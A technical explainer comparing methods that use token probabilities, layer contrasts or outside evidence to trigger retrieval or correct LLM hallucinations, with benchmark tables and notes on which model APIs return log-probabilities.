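A good trigger should beat the simplest alternative, which is to search once for every question. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods with this baseline on Llama 3.1 8B. Eight were complete systems such as FLARE and DRAGIN. The other 27 were uncertainty scores, used to decide once per question whether to search. The model first answers from memory, and if its answer looks doubtful, the software searches once and the model answers again.

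The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the correct answer, on 500 questions from each dataset. The last row uses the highest token entropy in the answer, one of the best of the 27 scores.

| Method | TriviaQA | Searches | Natural Questions | Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6 | 0 | 44.6 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 |
| Always search once | 61.0 | 1 | 49.6 | 1 | 37.4 | 1 |
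| FLARE | 64.8 | 1.39 | 45.0 | 2.07 | 42.4 | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6 | 2.06 | 48.0 | 2.24 | 45.6 | 2.92 |
| Highest token entropy | 65.0 | 0.22 | 50.6 | 0.73 | 37.6 | 0.95 |

The simple entropy trigger was most useful on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer many questions without searching and did slightly worse when it always searched. With the trigger, the model searched for about one question in five and scored 4 points higher than when it always searched. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trigger led to a search for 95% of the questions, so it was almost the same as always searching. FLARE and DRAGIN did better there because they could search several times, which helps when a question needs two facts and the second depends on the first.

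Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method's score predicted whether the model could answer correctly from memory. DRAGIN's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 on the six datasets, and FLARE's was between 0.51 and 0.62. Average token entropy did better on every dataset, with 0.62 to 0.74. DRAGIN's trigger was therefore close to guessing, so its accuracy, which was among the best, presumably came from its repeated searches and better queries.

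Saving searches doesn't always save money or time, because the model has to write a draft before the software can measure its uncertainty. Suppose that a model call costs m, a search costs s, and the trigger searches for a share r of the questions. Always searching costs s + m per question. The trigger costs m for the draft plus r(s + m) for the searches and second answers, so it is cheaper only if

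r < s / (s + m)

If a search takes as much compute as a model call, the trigger saves compute over searching for every question only when it starts a search for fewer than half of them. It did so on TriviaQA, but not on the other two datasets in the table. The limit is somewhat higher in practice, because documents make the input longer and the second call then takes more compute.

The right threshold also depends on the questions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved a trigger from one dataset to another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the trigger tended to cause more searches. *Decide Then Retrieve*, a 2026 paper on a similar uncertainty trigger, found that accuracy rose slightly with more frequent searching and fell only a little with less frequent searching.

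### QuCo-RAG

A trigger based on token probabilities cannot respond to an error that the model makes with confidence. In an example from *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* and named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov. DRAGIN's score for that name was too low to trigger a search. It searched only at the mother's name, with the query "Igor Maslennikov mother", so the search could not correct the first mistake. FLARE did search, but its query also contained the wrong director.

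QuCo-RAG ignores the model's confidence and looks at training text instead. It uses an index of the roughly 4 trillion tokens that developers used to train the OLMo 2 models, and makes two checks:

1. Before the model writes, the software counts how often the names in the question appear in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches with the user's question.
2. After each sentence, a small model extracts its claims as two names and a relation, such as "composer, studied in, Vienna". If the two names never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other anywhere in the training text, the software searches for the first name and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

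The query in the second check leaves out "Vienna", so the suspected error can't skew the search. The table gives exact match scores and the number of searches per question for OLMo 2 13B.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | Searches | HotpotQA | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.5 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| One search | 28.9 | 1 | 29.7 | 1 |
| A search for every sentence | 28.8 | 4.36 | 14.6 | 6.48 |
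| FLARE | 26.2 | 0.93 | 15.3 | 1.69 |
| DRAGIN | 28.5 | 1.27 | 19.5 | 1.96 |
| ETC | 29.7 | 1.22 | 29.3 | 0.85 |
| QuCo-RAG | 41.7 | 2.50 | 35.0 | 1.70 |

QuCo-RAG was clearly the most accurate, but on 2WikiMultihopQA it searched about twice as often as DRAGIN or ETC. The extra searches alone don't explain its lead, since searching for every sentence improved accuracy almost not at all on that dataset. But QuCo-RAG also writes its queries differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from how it decides when to search.

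Another test by Min and colleagues better isolates the effect of choosing when to search. They ran OLMo 2 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA with only the first check, which triggers a search when the question's names are rare and uses the same query as ordinary retrieval. This was more accurate than searching for every question, scoring 27.6 compared with 23.7, and it needed 0.76 searches per question.

Min and colleagues also grouped the questions by how common the names in them were. When the names never appeared in the training text, DRAGIN scored 12.2 and FLARE 11.1, no better than the 12.8 without retrieval, while QuCo-RAG scored 22.8. They suggest that the models could not recognize their own uncertainty about rare names. But DRAGIN searched as often on these questions as on others, about 1.3 times each. A single search with the user's question also helped little, with a score of 13.9, so poor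 search queries may explain the result as well as poor decisions about when to search.

The second check also misses some errors, because two names can appear together for reasons unrelated to the claim. If the composer gave concerts in Vienna, the false claim that she studied there would pass. Min and colleagues collected wrong answers and found that the check caught only about half of the false sentences in them. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names did appear together but the relation was wrong. Adding a search of the training text for the whole claim raised the detection rate to about 80% and exact match by about 2 points, but required at least one more search per question.

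### Chatbots that decide when to search

Many chatbots can now call a search tool themselves, so the software no longer has to infer from token probabilities that a document is needed. Jiang and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2023 by giving text-davinci-003 a few examples, in its prompt, of how to write a search request in the middle of an answer. It scored 42.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0 for FLARE. The model requested too few searches, so the researchers had to add 2 to the logit of the bracket that opens a request. But it had learned to search only from those few examples.

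Min and colleagues compared QuCo-RAG with OpenAI's web search on two 2025 models. They used OLMo's training text as a substitute for OpenAI's training text. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4.1 | 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA, GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 54.7 | 50.1 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| One search | 60.0 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 42.9 |
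| FLARE | 49.8 | not possible | 38.7 | not possible |
| The model's own web search | 42.9 | 48.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| QuCo-RAG | 64.6 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 48.4 |

The low scores for web search are weak evidence that the models chose the wrong times to search. The other methods searched a copy of Wikipedia, which suits these questions, while the web tool searched the open web. Exact match also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. On F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, GPT-5-chat scored higher on 2WikiMultihopQA with web search (69.8) than without retrieval (67.0).

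The FLARE row has gaps because FLARE needs token probabilities and could not run on the service for GPT-5-chat. In July 2026, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026, *Beyond Self-Knowledge*) also could not get usable log-probabilities for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 from the services they used, so they asked each model for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the software fetched up to five passages and the model answered again. The table gives averages over 3,000 questions for each model.

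| Rule | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search for a random selection of the same size | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Choose the better of "never" and "always" for each question, with hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

The confidence trigger used 20% fewer passages than always searching, but 28% more tokens, because every question needed a provisional answer. Its advantage in accuracy over always searching was small. The difference was statistically significant in only 3 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and one of those three favored always searching.

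Some of the trigger's advantage over always searching did not come from its choice of questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trigger searched for all of GPT-5.5's questions, as the "always" rule does, yet its F1 was 0.015 higher. On Natural Questions, it skipped the search for only 6 of 500 questions, which could change the average by at most 0.012, but the measured gain was 0.034. One possible cause is failed calls, which Sah and colleagues scored as zero. The trigger was more selective with Gemini on TriviaQA, where it searched for 19% of the questions and scored 0.765, compared with 0.742 for always searching.

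Training can make a model's stated uncertainty a better trigger for retrieval. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The model reached an exact-match score of 41.6% over five datasets while triggering retrieval on 48.1% of questions. FLARE and DRAGIN scored lower and retrieved far more often.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not show whether a search is worthwhile. The benefit of a search is

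P(a wrong answer becomes right) − P(a right answer becomes wrong)

Confidence estimates the chance that the current answer is right, but not whether a search would improve it. For example, the model may be very uncertain about a composer's birth year, but a search won't help if no document mentions it.

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested this with three open models. For each question, he prepared three batches of passages, some useful and some distracting, and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence after each batch. He could then compare stopping rules on the same answers. The table gives the percentage of all questions that GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly. MuSiQue is another set of questions that combine several facts.

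| Rule | HotpotQA | Batches | MuSiQue | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 51.6 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Always one batch | 78.2 | 1 | 43.3 | 1 |
| Always three batches | 89.3 | 3 | 61.7 | 3 |
| Stop when stated confidence reaches 0.7 | 70.7 | 0.44 | 45.6 | 1.16 |
| The same, after calibrating the confidence | 78.7 | 1.43 | 28.9 | 2.59 |

Always reading three batches was the most accurate rule for all three models. On HotpotQA, the calibrated trigger did about as well as always reading one batch, but read more. On MuSiQue, it often gave no answer, because confidence was still below 0.7 after the third batch. Of the answers it did give, 80% were correct, compared with 50% before calibration. The comparison favors fixed rules because the prepared batches contained the passages needed to answer the question, which a real search may never find, and because leaving a question unanswered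 counted as a failure. Chhikara concludes that a system needs a separate estimate of how much another search would help.

None of these experiments compares a token-probability trigger with the search decisions of a current chatbot trained to use search tools. Sah and colleagues recorded whether each model suggested a search, but their system did not act on the suggestion. A token-level trigger could still help when a chatbot starts to answer without searching, because uncertainty about a particular date may appear only when the model is about to generate it. The trigger would be most useful where searches are slow or expensive and the model can answer most questions correctly without searching, as on TriviaQA. When searches are cheap and the questions are hard, searching every time is simpler and often at least as accurate.

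## Changing or undoing token choices during generation

Software can also respond to a doubtful token by choosing a different one, without searching for documents. Some methods do this before the token enters the answer, while others delete part of the answer and rewrite it.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

One early idea was to sample less freely where a sentence is likely to state a fact. Ordinary nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.9, and draws the next token from that set. In 2022, Nayeon Lee and colleagues argued that this randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its start, because the later words have to fit what the sentence has already said. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the limit with each token:

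pₜ = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a number below 1, and ω is a floor that preserves some variety. The limit returns to p at the start of each sentence.

In "She was born in the year 1871", the year is the seventh token. With p = 0.9, ordinary nucleus sampling would keep 1871, 1874 and 1878, whose probabilities add up to 0.95. With λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the limit has fallen to 0.48 by the seventh token, so only 1871 remains and the method chooses the same token as greedy decoding.

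### Why the most probable token can be wrong

Greedy decoding prevents errors that come from drawing an unlikely token by chance. But *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a very likely token can also lead to a wrong answer. If the most likely answer is a wrong year, such as 1871, greedy decoding gives that year every time a user repeats the question.

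In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which Northern European country has had the best scores since 2015 on PISA, an international test of school students. The reference answer is Estonia, but greedy decoding produced Finland. So did beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. Lowering the temperature would not help either, because it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Correcting such an error requires information beyond the model's final probabilities.

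### DoLa

DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), a 2023 method, looks for that information in the model's earlier layers by converting their activations into token probabilities, as Ruscio and Thompson later did. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises sharply between an early layer and the final one should be more likely to be correct.

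*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. At each position, the software searches a preset range of earlier layers for the one whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It removes every candidate token whose final-layer probability is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top candidate's. It then gives each remaining candidate a new probability proportional to its final-layer probability divided by its probability in the chosen layer.

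The table applies this to the composer's birth year, with invented figures for the early layer.

| Candidate | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.26 |
| 1874 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| 1878 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 1881 | 0.20 | 0.05 | removed | 0 |

DoLa now ranks 1874 highest because its probability grew the most. This helps if 1871 was likely in the early layers only because of a general pattern, such as that year being common in biographies. It hurts if 1871 was correct and already had a high probability in the early layers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that a token's probability can also grow across layers because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake.

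The same review breaks down one of DoLa's best-known results. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA 33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. This gain came from an increase in informative answers, from 69.0% to 92.4%, while the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

The gains also don't carry over to most other models. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. They suggest the gains don't carry over because, in models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer does little to identify the right answer.

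*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the method by using attention to choose the early layer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, describes a system that instead compares the model with two specially trained versions, one that tends to hallucinate and one that tends to be truthful. Another approach compares the model's predictions with and without a supplied document and favors the tokens that the document makes more likely. If the document contains a wrong date, the probability of that date may increase the most.

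### Monitoring Decoding

*Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) compares the model with a larger one from the same family rather than trusting the model's own confidence, which can be extremely high for a wrong token. In the paper's example, the most consistent of several sampled answers contained the wrong token "24". Sampling more full answers would mostly have repeated the mistake, but replacing that one token with "It" led the model to a correct answer.

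The system works on a few tokens at a time:

1. The smaller model writes a short group of tokens.
2. The larger model computes its own probability for each of them.
3. For each token, the software divides the larger model's probability by the smaller model's. It averages these ratios over the group, with slightly more weight on the earlier tokens.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the group joins the answer unchanged.
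5. Otherwise, the software tries the smaller model's top candidates at each position in the group, keeps the partial phrases with the highest ratios, and continues with the best one.

Suppose the smaller model gives 1871 a probability of 0.9 and 1874 a probability of 0.08, while the larger model gives them 0.2 and 0.7. The ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller model's is 0.22 for 1871, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. The ratio for 1874 is 8.75, so 1874 replaces it. A detector that used only the smaller model's confidence would have accepted 1871.

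Averaging can hide a bad token, just as it can with ordinary token probabilities. Ratios of 0.2, 1 and 2 average about 1.07, so a group containing one very suspicious token would pass.

Chang and colleagues tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using models with 27 or 70 billion to monitor them. The table gives scores with greedy decoding and then with monitoring. The TruthfulQA score combines truth and informativeness, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

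| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9 → 44.1 | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.4 → 46.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43.6 → 50.2 | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

The method improved every score, while DoLa lowered 11 of the 12 scores on the same questions. But the comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to let the larger model answer by itself. A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter monitor already has that option, so the method is worthwhile only if it gets most of the larger model's accuracy and costs less to run.

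It is unclear how much the method slows generation, because the reported figures conflict. With Llama 2, the time per token rose from 19.9 to 113.8 milliseconds, which means generation took 5.7 times as long. The same table reports 19 tokens per second, compared with 51 for greedy decoding, which would mean it took only 2.7 times as long. By either figure, the method was faster than the sampling methods in the comparison, which took 9 to 16 times as long as greedy decoding.

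Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can't correct errors about facts missing from its training data. It would also miss a widely repeated falsehood that both models learned, because they would assign it similar probabilities.

### Token-Guard

Token-Guard uses no second model. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, score each candidate token with a formula in which the token probability has less than half of the weight:

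score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × token probability

The similarity is the cosine between the candidate token's list of activations in the model's second-to-last layer and the average list for the tokens already accepted. For the first token, the software uses the average for the user's input instead. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The software rejects candidates that score below 0.4.

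A candidate with a similarity above 0.67 passes whatever its probability, because 0.6 × 0.67 is already 0.4. Rival facts of the same kind probably have similar activations, so the similarity may not help much in distinguishing 1871 from 1874. If both have the same similarity, their scores differ only because of their token probabilities, by 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.22), or about 0.15.

Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment, which gets its own score. The average token score counts for 50%, the smoothness of the activations from one token to the next for 30%, and the segment's similarity to the user's input for 20%. A segment with values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on these three measures scores 0.63. The software keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For those in between, it has the model rewrite the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbors, then scores the segment again,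 up to three times.

In the last stage, the software assembles segments into complete chains of reasoning and scores each chain for factual support and logical consistency. If the combined score is below 0.7, the model generates again. After two failed rounds, the system replies that it cannot answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions about supplied texts, covering finance, medicine, history, American football and other subjects. The mean F1 score for word overlap rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3 8B. The best competing method reached 34.7 and 45.8, respectively. The gains were generally smaller on medical questions. Zhu and colleagues explain that the method can't supply missing knowledge.

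Some of the improvement comes from the prompt. Token-Guard's instructions tell the model to rely on the supplied text and to use the dataset's answer format, which can raise word overlap even when the facts are the same. The table shows the mean F1 for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets when the researchers removed one part of Token-Guard at a time. Without any of the parts, the model's mean F1 was 29.5.

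| Version | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Full Token-Guard | 56.2 |
| Without its prompt | 43.9 |
| Without token scoring | 37.3 |
| Without segment scoring | 49.7 |
| Without the final rounds of regeneration | 52.1 |

Token scoring made the largest difference, but the test removed the whole score, so it doesn't show how much token probability contributes. The method also did poorly on long texts with a small model. On RAGTruth, it scored 15.7 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 32.7.

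Token-Guard is slow. On four of the datasets, it averaged 113 seconds and 12,113 generated tokens per question, compared with about 10 seconds and 777 tokens for step-by-step reasoning. Zhu and colleagues do not report a time for plain decoding, which would probably be even faster.

### DESCAPE

Ryu and colleagues' method, DESCAPE, measures how strongly a candidate token depends on a particular part of the network and uses this as a warning sign. They focused on the feed-forward modules, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual recall. They set the output of these modules to zero in one block of neighboring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of correct answers fell. The most important block was layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B.

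For a candidate token v, the attribution signal is

δ(v) = ln p(v) − ln p₀(v)

where p(v) is the normal probability and p₀(v) is the probability with that block switched off. A value of 3 means that switching off the block makes the token about 20 times less likely. The signal was close to zero for function words and higher for names, numbers and other factual tokens. Unusually high values were more common for wrong tokens than for right ones. Computing δ directly takes a second run of the model at every step, so Ryu and colleagues trained a small probe to estimate it from one run.

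DESCAPE adds a bonus for moderate values and a penalty for very high ones:

score(v) = ln p(v) + 0.3 (if δ is at least 0.5 but below 3) − 0.5 × (δ − 3) (if δ is above 3)

DESCAPE uses these scores in a beam search that keeps five partial answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 5, while "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 and a δ of 2. Finland scores −0.69 − 1.0 = −1.69 and Estonia scores −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90, so Estonia ranks higher despite its lower probability. In Ryu and colleagues' real example, DESCAPE also changed the answer to Estonia.

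The table compares DESCAPE with greedy decoding and ordinary beam search. FreshQA contains questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. The last two columns give F1.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | FreshQA | FActScore | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | 44.4 | 33.0 | 47.1 | 25.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, beam search | 44.9 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 24.4 | 58.5 |
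| Llama 3.1 8B, DESCAPE | 48.5 | 33.2 | 67.2 | 23.4 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B, greedy | 41.6 | 33.3 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B, beam search | 42.6 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 13.7 | 58.4 |
| Mistral 7B, DESCAPE | 43.4 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 15.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, greedy | 39.7 | 29.8 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, beam search | 41.5 | 33.7 | 41.4 | 20.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DESCAPE | 42.2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

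Most of the differences are small, especially compared with beam search. The exception is Llama's score on biographies, which rose by 20 points over greedy decoding. In a separate test on 100 examples, turning on the bonus and penalty raised this score only from 57.8 to 61.6, so most of the 20-point gain may come from another part of the setup. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative (from 69.9% to 78.2%) but were true slightly less often (from 62.9% to 62.0%), much like the result with DoLa.

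On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE scored slightly higher with the probe's estimates than with the real signal for all three models, even though the probe recognized only about 70% of Llama's high-risk tokens. This makes it less certain that the gains depend on measuring δ accurately. Ryu and colleagues also warn that false alarms can penalize correct tokens.

DESCAPE's main advantage is speed. It took 27.5 milliseconds per token with Llama, 10% longer than greedy decoding, while ordinary beam search took 54% longer. That speed depends on a rule that stops the search early. Without the rule, the time per token roughly doubled in a small test.

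### Adjusting activations before the answer begins

Other methods change the model's activations, which in turn changes its token probabilities. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), for example, adds a fixed list of numbers to the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens. According to *Training-Free Interventions*, ITI raised LLaMA 7B's combined score on TruthfulQA from 30.5 to 42.3. But the model's average loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41, so it typically gave the actual next token a probability about 22% lower than before.

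In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) try to limit such edits to questions that the model is likely to get wrong. Their classifier averages a middle layer's activations over the question and predicts whether the answer will be right. Token probabilities can't be used for this prediction because the model hasn't written any of the answer yet. On test sets with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the classifier was correct 66% to 77% of the time. Including the answer in its input usually raised its accuracy, to as much as 84%.

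If the classifier gives the model a 30% chance or less of answering correctly, a second small network changes the activations at the last token of the question. This network was trained on questions the model had answered wrongly, using the activations the model produced when the correct answer followed the question. GPT-4o then compared normal and adjusted answers to Natural Questions. Across the models, the adjusted answers won at least 60% of the comparisons. Alnuhait and colleagues describe the adjusted outputs as 34.4% more factual on average, but that figure is the difference between the two win rates, so it doesn't mean that errors fell by that much.

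The method added an average of 3.16 seconds to a run of 400 prompts that normally took about 260 seconds, an increase of 1.2%. It needs labeled answers for training and a separate classifier for each model.

### Going back after a failed check

Once a wrong name is in the text, adjusting later tokens may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. A system with rollback can delete the name and everything after it, but it has to determine when to go back and how far.

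*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied these decisions in computer code, where software can test unfinished work automatically. The model writes one line at a time. After each line, the system checks the syntax, runs example tests and looks for repetition. It uses only these checks to decide whether to go back. It normally returns to the line where the error appeared. If that location is invalid, or the same place fails more than twice in a row, it returns to the most uncertain statement so far, usually the one containing the highest-entropy token. After going back, it makes the failed continuation slightly less likely and tries again.

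The table shows how CodeLlama 7B did on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 23% |
| Checks decide when and where to go back | 33% |
| The same, with uncertainty helping to decide where | 39% |
| Rollback guided by uncertainty instead of the checks | 27% |

Most of the gain came from the checks. Using uncertainty added six percentage points, or about ten tasks, in a single run with one model. In a separate test with the same limit on generated tokens, the full system solved 41% of the tasks, compared with 32% for going back to the reported error and 23% for starting from scratch. It also used the fewest tokens. On 90 harder programming problems, the full system solved four and the other two methods solved two each.

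These results do not show that rollback corrects facts. Tests often catch mistakes in a program, but the system would need a document or another model to find a wrong birth year in a biography, because the text reads normally. Entropy may also be worse at locating factual errors than errors in code. In Wu and colleagues' data, average entropy was highest for broken syntax (1.85) and much lower for errors caused by unsuitable values (0.70). A wrong date is probably more like an unsuitable value.

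Entropy could still help locate the original mistake when a check fails later in the answer. If a search contradicts the claim that the composer studied "under the court organist", the cause may be the earlier choice of "Vienna", where the model spread probability over several cities. Going back to that token would let the model change both the city and the teacher.

Some rollback systems do deal with factual errors. Ryu and colleagues mention DSVD, a 2025 method that goes back when it detects a wrong token in the model's answer. They object that the same model both checks and rewrites the text, so it may repeat its mistake. Systems that describe images can use the image as outside evidence:

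- *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) presents a system that checks each object the model names. If an object fails the check, the software returns to the first token of its name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue differently.
- *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes a model trained to use a special token to mark doubtful passages. When the probability of that token rises above a threshold, the software goes back to the last passage marked as confident. If several new attempts fail, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence. If those attempts fail too, the user gets the answer with a warning.

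### LettucePrevent

*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) also relies on outside evidence, a document that the user supplies, but it acts before a token enters the text. Beccard trained a detector with 68 million parameters to recognize claims that a document does not support. At each step, the detector examines the chatbot's top candidate tokens, and the software sharply lowers the logit of any that the detector flags.

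Token probability has a minor role. To save time, the software can skip the detector whenever the top candidate's probability is above a set value. This assumes confident tokens are safe, but a chatbot can contradict a document with high confidence.

The table shows results on 450 test prompts from RAGTruth. Another automatic detector counted the unsupported passages.

| Chatbot | Detector skipped when the top probability exceeds | Change in unsupported passages | Added time |
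|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | never skipped | −26.6% | 742% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.99 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | +1.7% | 144% |

Only the result for Llama 2 was statistically significant. Beccard attributes this to differences in how the models split text into tokens, because the detector was trained on text split the way Llama 3.1 splits it. But the test can't separate this effect from that of the other settings, since the detector ran at every step only for Llama 2. The detector is also weak, with an F1 of 0.39 for finding unsupported tokens during generation.

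A much simpler filter worked better for numbers. It blocks any number written in digits that does not appear in the document. On 942 summaries, it removed 65% to 86% of the unsupported numbers in digits from all three chatbots and added only 5% to 9% to the running time. But it also blocks correct results of calculations. If a document gives revenue of 2,400 million in one year and 3,100 million in the next, the chatbot can't report that revenue grew by 29%.

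## Cost, access and warnings in a working chatbot

A developer who wants to add error warnings to a chatbot may not be able to get token probabilities from the model. If they are available, the developer still has to decide how many false alarms users will accept and how long they will wait for a check. The warnings also have to make sense to users, who interpret confidence figures in very different ways.

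### Which models return log-probabilities

Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to it. In OpenAI's API, one setting returns the log-probability of each token in the answer, and another also returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. But support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models.

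OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model when it came out in September, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers using the GPT-6 family must remove log-probability settings from any request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, so developers can apparently get log-probabilities from them by giving up reasoning. The option isn't available for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The changelog's 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention log-probabilities.

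Some models return the log-probability of the chosen token but not those of the alternatives. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested four older models. All four returned the chosen token's log-probability, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when the user asked for two or more candidates. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 then worked with 20 candidates, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. With only the chosen token's probability, a detector can use the lowest token probability in a name, but it can't calculate entropy or CCP.

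Google added log-probabilities and later withdrew them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail that day. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models", but it gave no reason. The log-probability setting is also missing from Google's newer Interactions API, according to a third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

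Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. Because it doesn't return an error, a badly written detector could treat the missing values as high confidence.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Candidates per token |
|---|---|---|
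| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Yes, according to J_Kvt | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3 series | No | None |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | None |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Whole vocabulary |

Twenty candidates are enough for most of the scores, since WEPR stopped improving at about ten. The restriction on reasoning matters more. The final answer's token probability is a weak signal after reasoning, so the main loss is the more informative probabilities inside the reasoning. Anthropic's compatible interface leaves the reasoning out of the response.

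Repeated sampling, which works without log-probabilities, has also become less convenient. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns only one answer per request, and newer OpenAI models reject the setting that asks for several at once, so ten samples take ten requests.

Methods that change token choices need even more access. OpenAI's API lets a developer raise or lower the logits of particular tokens by up to 100, but the developer has to set these values before the model starts writing. A method such as DESCAPE, which rescores the candidate tokens at every step, therefore needs an open-weight model.

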